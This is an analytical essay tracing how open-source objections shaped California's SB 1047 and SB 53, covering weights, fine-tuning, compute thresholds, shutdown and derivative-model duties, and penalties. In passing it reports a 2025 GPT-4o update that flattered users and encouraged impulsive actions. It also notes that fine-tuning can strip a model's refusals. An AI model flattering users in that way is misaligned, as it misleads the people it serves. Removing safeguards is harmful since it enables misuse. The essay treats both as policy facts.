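# How open-source objections reshaped California's frontier AI law, from SB 1047 to SB 53

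## Background: the two bills and what makes open-weight models different

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, two California bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent the models, or modified copies of them, from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage such risks.

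Much of the fight over SB 1047 concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Open-source advocates and some academics and investors argued that the bill would make releasing such models legally dangerous. SB 53, the law California eventually enacted, lacks most of what they objected to, but it is harder to determine whether their objections were the reason.

### Weights, release and fine-tuning

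An AI model of the kind both bills cover is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm shows the model examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), uses nearly the same words.

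A model's weights are a long list of numbers, but the file is small enough to download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the company's two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters, stored in a 60.8-gibibyte file. Downloading it takes about an hour and a half on a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and the model can then run on a single high-end chip.

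The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls. People type into a chatbot or have their software send requests through a programming interface (an API), and they receive only the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can query to releases of weights, code and training data with no restrictions on use. Strictly, "open source" describes only the most open level. People routinely apply the term to Meta's Llama models, which come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. For the two California bills, the important line comes earlier, at the level where outsiders can download the weights, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

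Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights. It takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Many people therefore use it to adapt models for purposes such as legal drafting, medical notes or work in a minority language. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run it on their own machines and can monitor or refuse jobs.

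### What 10^26 operations measures

Both bills apply only to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The figure is the total number of operations performed during training, not a measure of the computer's speed or the finished model's size.

Legislators want a computing threshold because training computation roughly indicates how capable a model will be. The research group Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), calls it a useful proxy for capability, citing its link with benchmark scores. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, when the model's capabilities are still unknown. SB 1047 adapted its computing thresholds from President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento*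 (2024), and added a cost test of $100 million. SB 53 has no cost test, and its computation count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer itself.

The gpt-oss-120b model gives a sense of the scale. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the ceiling is

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations,

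or about a thirteenth of the threshold. Allowing for faster, lower-precision arithmetic might double that. Either way, a model that several million people a month download falls well outside both bills.

The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, five months after the veto. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2024 debate was therefore about future releases. Wiener's side could fairly say that the bill covered no open-weight model then in use, but opponents could fairly answer that it would cover the ones they expected to build on next.

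### Why releasing weights ends the developer's control

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models, so the two can be compared directly. On 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI restored the earlier version without users having to do anything.

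In August of that year, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at over 3 million a month. If a fault like April's had turned up in this model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to take down the old one, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working as before.

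The developer also cannot see how people use a downloaded model. The model runs on the user's own hardware or on rented machines, so no request passes through the developer's servers. The developer cannot detect when someone asks for help with a weapon, and there is no account it could close to cut off that person's access.

A developer also can't ensure that safeguards stay in place after it releases a model's weights. Many of the protections around a closed model are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and anyone running the weights themselves can leave these programs out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling them as trivial. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but fine-tuning can do it, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models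 for that purpose. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

The contrast with closed models has limits. Users can get around closed models' safeguards too, with clever prompts, and taking a model off the big hosting sites deters casual misusers, though not determined ones. In a July 2024 report on open-weight models, the federal telecommunications agency NTIA added that very large models tend to run in commercial data centers, where legal demands are more effective than on a laptop. But NTIA also described how the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution, which leaves no host to send a takedown request to.

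An open-weight developer has to take its safety measures before release. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the gpt-oss training data. It then fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological and cyber misuse to estimate what an attacker could achieve, and concluded that even the altered versions stayed below its "High" capability threshold. This result covers only one model and the fine-tuning methods used at the time. If a better method appears later, OpenAI cannot change the weights it has already released.

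### Why this matters for a law with duties after release

Any developer can test a model before release, publish the results and guard the weights against theft. The developer of a closed model can also shut it down, watch for misuse, repair faults and block dangerous modifications for as long as it runs the service. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do these things for copies on other people's machines, however much it spends.

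Governments also have little power to withdraw a model once its weights are public. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company restored global access two weeks later. Anthropic could switch access off and on because it alone held the weights. The same order against an open-weight model already on a million hard drives would stop new downloads from the official page but do little else.

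A legislature that wants duties to continue after release must decide which copies of a model they cover. If they cover every copy, a developer can be sure of complying only by not publishing the weights, so the law in effect bans open release above the threshold, whether or not anyone intended that. If they cover only the copies a developer controls, open-weight developers can comply easily, but the law doesn't reach the copies that worry its supporters. Making developers liable for harm done with modified copies is a middle option. It doesn't require the impossible, but a developer's liability for each release would depend on what strangers do with the model later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the question of who should answer for modified models as unsettled.

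A legislature can also focus the law's requirements on the period before release or on the release itself. NTIA reasoned that any restriction on the availability of weights works best on unreleased models. Disclosure duties also avoid much of the difficulty, since a developer can publish a safety document whether or not it releases the weights.

The choice is hard because open weights are valuable and open models trail closed ones too closely for their risks to be already familiar. Open weights let poorer institutions build on models they could never afford to train, let outside researchers examine those models, and let a hospital run one without sending patient records to anyone else. The *Singapore Consensus* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, while the *International AI Safety Report* puts the gap at less than a year. A capability that alarms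 regulators in a closed model may well be available for download within a year.

### Timeline

Legislators amended SB 1047 repeatedly during its one year in the legislature. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists five amended versions dated between 5 June and 22 August 2024 alone. After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to develop a policy framework for regulating these models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

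| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate approves the amended bill, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| March 2025 | The Working Group publishes its draft report |
| 17 June 2025 | The Working Group publishes its final report |
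| 13 September 2025 | The Senate gives SB 53 its final approval, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the 13 September vote, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives the effective date. SB 53 was already before the legislature when the Working Group published its draft report, so the report can explain only the changes legislators made from March onward.

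### Four tests of influence

California moved from a bill with a shutdown requirement to a law built on disclosure. Open-source advocates had demanded a change of this kind, but that sequence alone does not prove that they caused it. Four tests help assess whether they caused a given change, which can pass some tests and fail others.

**Did the change follow the objection?** This is easy to check because the drafts are dated, and a complaint from July cannot explain an amendment from June. It is also the weakest test, because by August 2024 so many people had objected to so much of SB 1047 that almost any amendment came after somebody's complaint.

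SB 1047's final text limits the shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". This wording closely fits the open-weight objection and gives a closed developer almost no relief, since it controls nearly all of its copies. When a legislature deletes a duty altogether, it is much harder to tell whose objection mattered. Dropping an audit requirement, for example, pleases everyone who would have had to pay for an audit.

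There is direct testimony that SB 1047's drafters responded to open-source objections, but the stated reasons for SB 53 were different. By Kohler's account, Wiener argued that SB 1047 reflected the open-source community's concerns, and cited the "controlled by the developer" amendments and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a sponsor looking for votes has every reason to seem accommodating. For SB 53, an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented a set of amendments as carrying out the Working Group's recommendations. The enacted law's opening findings credit the Working Group with "sound principles" and do not mention open-weight models.

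Other causes might explain the change as well. Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and both would have had to comply with it for their closed models. Members of Congress called its requirements premature. Meta's opposition is hard to classify because it was both the best-known American publisher of open-weight models and a very large company facing a new regulator.

Open-source objections and the Working Group could both have shaped SB 53. If the objections helped bring about the veto of SB 1047, the veto led to the Working Group, and the Working Group shaped SB 53, then the objections mattered even though the bill's drafters named only the Working Group in 2025. Showing this requires separate evidence of what led Newsom to veto SB 1047, what the Working Group's experts took from the dispute, and what legislators took from the experts.

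## How SB 1047's shutdown and modified-model rules changed from draft to draft

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047: the bill as introduced on 7 February 2024, ten amended versions, and the enrolled bill of 3 September, which went to Newsom. Nearly all the changes that helped open-weight developers came in June and August, after the Senate first passed the bill.

Comparing the bill's versions shows when a change was made, at least to within the gap between two printings, and who gained from its wording, but not why Wiener or a committee made it. The best contemporary evidence of motive comes from an Assembly committee's June analysis and a sponsor's August memo, both written by defenders of the bill.

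### The February bill

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar performance. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

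A developer that could make the determination certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Otherwise, before training began, the developer had to secure the weights, write a safety protocol and build the capability for a full shutdown. After training, it tested the model and could try for the determination again. If it failed a second time, it could release the model only with safeguards against misuse, and it had to hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

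The determination had to allow for "the possibility of posttraining modifications", a term that covered further training and the removal of safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Closed and open-weight developers faced the same test, but any developer that failed it had to be able to shut its model down, which a closed developer could do and an open-weight developer could not.

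The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, including "all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices" in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". It defined "person" to include any individual, company or nongovernmental organization. Read literally, the bill barred a developer from starting training until it had the ability to stop every copy on every private computer. No open-weight developer could do this for downloaded copies. The drafters may have meant "a person" to be the developer alone, and a court might have agreed, but nothing in the text limited it that way.

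The rules on modified models were almost as broad. A derivative model was any copy of a model, modified or not, and any combination of it with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition, so a model that someone else had retrained for months would still count as a derivative of the original. Before releasing a model without a positive safety determination, the developer had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from being able to cause critical harm with the model or a derivative, or from using the model to create a derivative that caused such harm. The developer also had to set "reasonable requirements" for people who built derivatives. An open-weight developer can write requirements into a licence, but it often doesn't know who has downloaded the model, so it is unlikely to be able to enforce them.

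SB 1047 already addressed open-source models when Wiener introduced it, so public objections to the bill cannot explain those provisions. The introduced bill defined an open-source model as one that people may freely obtain, modify and redistribute, and it gave the Frontier Model Division an advisory committee on such models. The committee was to write evaluation guidelines for open-source models without hazardous capabilities and advise on incentives such as tax credits. But the shutdown and derivative rules did not use the definition. Either the drafters didn't see that these rules conflicted with open release, or they accepted the conflict for the most dangerous models.

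These rules changed little in the spring. By 8 April, the bill treated developers who made an honest mistake about a positive safety determination as compliant if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the other duties. Stopping operation would work for a developer that still held the only copy, but not for one that had already published the weights.

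The bill's 16 April text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional by changing "shall" to "may". The standard for getting the exemption and the definition of full shutdown stayed the same. Senators amended the bill five times in all without narrowing whose computers the shutdown definition covered. The Senate passed the bill by a vote of 32–1. The law firm Foley dates the vote to 21 May.

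### How the shutdown duty came to follow control

The California Legislature's text of 5 June gave open-weight developers their first real relief. It replaced "a person" in the shutdown definition with the original model's developer or the operator of a computing cluster, a large bank of linked machines. It also added an exception for models obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This is in effect an ordinary open licence, under which anyone who accepts the terms may have the model. The same text limited incident reports to the original model and to derivatives in the developer's custody, control or possession.

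MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* linked the exception to open-source advocates' worry that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement. In a letter opposing the amended bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, granted that "recent amendments take important steps in responding to the open-source community". Because the Chamber still wanted to defeat the bill, its concession is better evidence that the amendments responded to open-source objections than a sponsor's account would be.

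The June exception lasted two weeks. Before a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed a shorter definition of a full shutdown, and the next version of the bill is dated 20 June. The term would now mean stopping the training of a covered model, a covered model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". "Covered model derivative" was the new term for copies and modified versions.

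The committee called the shutdown requirement a "source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and wrote that its amendments would exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. Developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself. The committee added that open-source users need not fear downloading a model with an "immutable kill switch". The timing, wording and stated reason all point to open-source objections as the cause of these changes, which is not true of most of the bill's other amendments.

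The committee illustrated the open-source complaint with a letter from the Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber had called the 5 June exception hard to interpret and insufficient, and had also complained that developers might be liable for uses they could not control. The committee accepted the complaint about shutdown but not the one about liability. Objections from open-source developers can reach legislators through a business lobby with wider aims, and readers can't tell from the bill's text which group legislators were trying to satisfy.

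The second item in the new definition was "a covered model", with no mention of control. The European Audiovisual Observatory repeated that wording in its summary of the bill, written while the bill still included the Frontier Model Division, and noted that people called the duty a "kill switch". The omission was probably harmless, because unmodified copies counted as derivatives and the definition covered only controlled derivatives, which already excused downloaded copies. Drafters had nonetheless added the missing limit by 22 August. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows "a covered model controlled by a developer" in both that day's text and the enrolled bill. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* then stated explicitly that there was no shutdown requirement for released weights outside the developer's control.

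### The June changes that cut the other way

The Assembly committee narrowed the shutdown duty but made the rules on modified models stricter. Until then, the bill had exempted derivative models from most of its requirements. Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, a developer could have trained a model, copied it onto other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and covered model derivatives. It described evasion by the original developer, but the new wording was not limited to copies that developer kept.

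The committee also tightened the rule against releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Earlier drafts used the word "refrain", which the committee thought might only require developers to try their best. It changed the wording to say that a developer "shall not" release such a model, and the rule still covered risk from derivatives.

Finally, it abolished the limited duty exemption, including the test that had required developers to rule out dangerous modifications. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer had to know what a model could do before training it but could only find out by training it. The committee also reasoned that a bill that assumed models above a certain size were risky should not exempt some of them entirely. Neither reason had much to do with open models, and the Chamber's complaint applied whether or not a developer published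 weights. Every covered developer now had to assess the risk of critical harm.

In June, the committee also created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Frontier Model Division and reserved one seat for a member of the open-source community. It gave other seats to industry and academia, explaining that a mix of perspectives would keep the division's work fair. The reserved seat gave open-source developers their first vote, since the February bill had offered them only an advisory committee. In August, Wiener enlarged the board to nine members, adding expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, which reduced the open-source share from a fifth to a ninth.

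The seat still carried some power, because under the enrolled bill the board had to approve new rules on the amount of computation that made a model, or a fine-tuned version of one, a covered model. The bill also barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, so an open-source programmer who held shares in a covered developer could not have taken the seat.

### When the person who modifies a model becomes its developer

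A bill that holds the original developer responsible for modified versions of a model needs a threshold beyond which responsibility passes to the modifier. Someone who spends tens of millions of dollars on further training has arguably built a new model, while someone who spends a few hundred dollars adapting one plainly has not. SB 1047 had no such threshold at first, and the drafters added one later and changed it each time they revisited the issue.

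| Version | Fine-tuning needed to pass the line | If the original took 10^26 operations | If the original took 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to May | No amount was enough | No line | No line |
| 5 June | More than 25% of the original training computation | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Committee text, 18 June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| August | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

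Under the 5 June draft, a model fine-tuned past the 25% threshold no longer counted as a derivative, but the draft did not make clear whether it became a covered model in its own right. Developers who gave others access that allowed fine-tuning also had to give them enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

The committee's fixed threshold was simpler. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. If the original model was just above the bill's main threshold, this was slightly worse for its developer than the 25% rule, because the developer stayed responsible until fine-tuning used about 30% of the original training computation. If the model had been trained with ten times as much computation, the fixed threshold was much better for its developer, because responsibility passed at about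 3%.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that even this threshold was right. It cited leaked specifications for OpenAI's GPT-4, which it warned might not be reliable, that put the model's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that training data. Yet the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety against fine-tuning almost a third as large as its original training. The committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible".

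This was close to what open-weight developers were arguing, and it came from a committee that supported the bill. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027, when more evidence might exist, but it did not excuse the original developer in the meantime. So legislators understood the objection about modified models in June and left most of the burden in place.

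In August, Wiener added the $10 million test. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* listed it under "Open-source" and gave its purpose as "To further protect the open-source ecosystem". Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. Tech Policy Press described the amendment more narrowly, as protecting startups that fine-tune open-source models.

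The new test would have changed little at first. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and anyone spending less was already below the computing threshold. The $10 million floor would matter only if computing prices fell by more than two-thirds or the state lowered the computing threshold. Calvin stressed that no agency could change the floor, and that permanence was its main value. The floor protected people who modify open models against future regulators, but gave no direct relief to the companies that release those models.

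Another August amendment clarified that people took on obligations only if they did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. Otherwise, someone who downloaded an open model without knowing how much fine-tuning others had done might have crossed the threshold by adding a little more. Calvin expected common-law rules to stop groups from avoiding the bill by splitting one large run into several small ones.

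### From assurance to reasonable care

The standard for developers loosened twice. Until June, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to qualify for the exemption. The 5 June text changed this to "reasonable assurance" and added that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

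An assurance standard requires a developer to vouch that its model does not pose an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care is about the developer's conduct, so a developer meets that standard if it acted as a sensible person would, even if something terrible happens later. An open-weight developer can't vouch for what thousands of strangers will do with a model, but it can show that it tested fine-tuned versions and removed hazardous training data before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later.

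Still, the new standard stood to benefit every covered developer, and the drafters did not present it as a concession to open-source developers. Calvin gave it a separate heading and explained that models behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care was already the most common standard in tort law, which governs compensation for injuries.

Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, also influenced the August text by sending Wiener a letter proposing changes. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball, a critic of the bill from the start, wrote that Wiener had adopted many of them. But Ball thought the amended bill had lost the letter's approach to liability. He believed, while acknowledging that others disagreed, that Anthropic wanted the quality of a developer's safety plan to settle, or largely settle, whether the developer was liable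 after a disaster. The enrolled bill made the plan one of several considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive".

Much of the rest of the August package is even harder to credit to any one group. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, which critics of several kinds disliked, and moved its main tasks to an existing state agency. He also removed the penalty of perjury and a rule requiring uniform prices for access to models and computing clusters. Developers could specify their tests before release rather than before training. Civil penalties would apply only to developers' safety violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The bill no longer listed full shutdown or deletion of a model's weights as remedies a court might order, though courts could still grant injunctions. Calvin attributed the package to conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders",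 which is probably accurate but doesn't show which group prompted which change.

### Which duties still reached downloaded copies

The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's final text, distinguished between controlled and uncontrolled copies separately for each duty. Some provisions included the words "controlled by the developer", or nearly the same words, and others omitted them.

| Duty | Where it appears | Copies and modified versions covered |
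|---|---|---|
| Capability for full shutdown | 22602(k), 22603(a)(2) | Those the developer controls |
| Cybersecurity protections | 22603(a)(1) | Those the developer controls |
| Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours | 22603(g) | Those the developer controls |
| Reasonable care to take other measures against unreasonable risk | 22603(a)(8) | All |
| Reasonable care to put safeguards in place before use or release | 22603(b)(3) | All |
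| Reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to the model | 22603(b)(4) | All, as far as reasonably possible |
| Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | 22603(c) | All |

By August, the bill limited a developer's operational duties to what the developer controlled. These duties were switching machines off, securing them, and detecting when something had gone wrong with them. Open-weight developers no longer had to do these things for copies of their models held by other people.

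The duties without that limit mostly required developers to make a judgment before release. A developer had to take reasonable care to put "appropriate safeguards" in place so that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm. In its testing, it had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and it had to explain how its tests dealt with post-training modifications. A developer could meet these duties by testing modified versions itself and publishing the weights if the results were reassuring.

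If the results were alarming, though, an open-weight developer had fewer ways to comply. If fine-tuning made a model useful to someone building a biological weapon, a closed developer could cite its control over access, since the bill allowed testing to take safeguards into account. An open-weight developer would lose most of those safeguards on release. The same model could therefore be lawful to offer as a service but unlawful to publish. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk would have been harder for open-weight developers to satisfy, although the bill did not ban open release and many covered models might have passed.

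Even that ban had softened over the summer. The committee's June text prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model or derivative "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The enrolled text changed this to "will cause or materially enable". Replacing "can" with "will" shifted the test from what a model is capable of to how likely the harm is. This helped open-weight developers, because a capable open-weight model will nearly always be able to do harm in the wrong hands. It also helped closed developers, and Calvin's overview explains only the addition of "materially", not the change from "can" to "will".

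The bill never took effect, so it is unknown how a court would have applied reasonable care to the release of weights. The text listed four considerations: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and the rigour of the developer's work on risk. The comparison with other developers could have disadvantaged open-weight developers. If most developers of similar models kept their weights private, a plaintiff could have pointed to the protections that an open-weight release lacked. A defendant could have replied that the legislature had mentioned open models and chosen not to prohibit their release.

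### The gap for cheap fine-tuning

The enrolled bill defined a covered model derivative as an unmodified copy, a copy with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", certain fine-tuned copies, or a copy combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy qualified only if its fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The $10 million amendment therefore excluded copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less from the fine-tuned category, which the sponsors may not have intended.

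The word "exceeds" belongs in the definition of a new covered model, where a high cost makes the modifier responsible, but it produces an odd result in the definition of a derivative. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and no more than $30 million. A version that someone fine-tuned for $5,000 to remove its refusals isn't an unmodified copy or a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, and it cost far too little to be a fine-tuned derivative. The definition therefore doesn't cover it unless the user combined it with other software. If computing prices dropped by more than two-thirds, no fine-tuned copy could meet both the cost and computing conditions.

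The committee's June text did not have this problem, because it included every copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The August amendments added the dollar figure, and LegiPlex shows the wording in both the 22 August and enrolled versions. A drafter most likely copied the cost clause from one definition into the other without reversing it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* still described a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Calvin explained the $10 million floor as relief for people who fine-tune models and did not mention releasing the original developer from responsibility for their work.

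Taken literally, the wording would have given open-weight developers much of what they wanted, since cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to strip a model's safeguards. But they could not have relied on it completely. The bill also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled", and a court might well have decided that publishing a model enabled whatever someone did after modifying it. The safety protocol still had to address post-training modifications, including fine-tuning of any size. A court might also have treated "exceeds" as an obvious drafting error and read the definition as the sponsors described it.

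### Which harms counted

A developer's responsibility for modified models depended on what the bill treated as a critical harm. The drafters struggled with how to treat a model that contributes to a disaster that would have happened anyway. The February bill counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this excluded too many harms. The maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, for example, might escape responsibility because a person could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the comparison with a narrower exclusion for information that was already public.

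Wiener brought part of the comparison back in August. The enrolled bill excluded three kinds of harm:

- Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.
- Harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause it.
- Harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable.

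The exclusion for public information gave open-weight developers limited protection. The source had to be something "other than a covered model or covered model derivative", so a developer could not defend itself by showing that a rival's downloadable covered model would have given the same answer. Calvin also explained that a source only specialists could use would not count as public. A model that turned obscure virology papers into a method for releasing a bioweapon would still have enabled a critical harm.

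The exclusion based on causation was more useful. In Calvin's example, a malicious actor turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the actor could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model did not help, the developer had not materially enabled the harm. The sponsors' summary described this as asking whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning the harm would not have happened without it.

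Very few attackers could have trained a model costing over $100 million from scratch. The developer's defence would have been stronger if a comparable open-weight model was already available, because the attacker could have used that one instead. The first company to publish a model with a new dangerous capability would therefore have taken on more legal risk than those that followed. The explicit mention of "release" also confirmed that publishing weights could count as the act that enabled a harm.

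### Shutting down the machines instead

Operators of computing clusters, such as cloud companies, had their own duties when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model. They had to collect the customer's identity and payment details, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. The February version had required only a capability for shutdown "in the event of an emergency".

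The duty on cluster operators partly replaced what the original shutdown rule had demanded of developers. If someone ran an open-weight model on a very large cluster, the operator could cut off the machines without the developer's help. But the definition covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15, so a cluster that size would need about 100,000 of them. At full speed, it could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The duty could interrupt someone training a new frontier model, but it could do little about someone misusing a downloaded model on an office server or a few rented chips, which fell far below that scale.

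### What a violation could cost

The February bill set civil penalties as a share of what the model had cost to develop, excluding labour. From 5 June, the base was the market price of the computing power used to train it. The enrolled bill kept that base and allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums were

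first violation: 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million

later violation: 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million.

These penalties applied to violations from 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. An injury well short of mass casualties could be enough, so the text was broader than the summary in Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, which described fines for violations that caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Because a penalty required a violation, a developer that had taken reasonable care and met its other duties would not owe one merely because someone misused its model.

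The penalty might have been the smaller part of what a developer owed. The Attorney General could also seek monetary damages, punitive damages, legal costs and an injunction. Several of the bill's critical harms started at $500 million of damage, so compensation for one of them could be fifty times the maximum first penalty. An open-weight developer would also face this risk for as long as copies of its model existed, because it could still be sued over whether it had been careless in releasing the model, even after it stopped distributing it.

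The enrolled bill would have voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability for a violation, or shifted it to someone else, in exchange for access to the developer's products. The February and 5 June texts had no such rule, so the drafters added it later that summer, while they were easing other burdens on open models. Hyperdimensional called broad liability waivers a key part of open-source software's success. Under SB 1047, a company could still have published a model with a licence making users responsible for what they did with it, but the licence would not have protected the company from a claim that releasing the model broke the law.

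## What open-source advocates, academics and investors objected to, and the replies

Most of the public argument over SB 1047 took place between late April and September 2024, while legislators were still rewriting the bill, so an objection that was right in May could be wrong by August. Critics sometimes attacked wording that was already gone. NVCA, the trade body for American venture capital firms, still objected in its August *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) to the "hazardous capability" certification that an Assembly committee had struck out in June. Supporters, meanwhile, sometimes described protections that the text did not yet contain.

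The letters and essays don't show whom their arguments persuaded, and some of the persuading took place in private. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, described an "open and constructive dialogue" with Wiener's team about possible changes. It still had deep concerns, and on 8 August it sent Wiener, the Assembly and Newsom's office a joint letter with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. Wiener's August amendments followed a week later. The public documents don't show how much those amendments owed to the letter, the earlier conversations, or other people making the same points.

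### Shutting down a model that anyone can download

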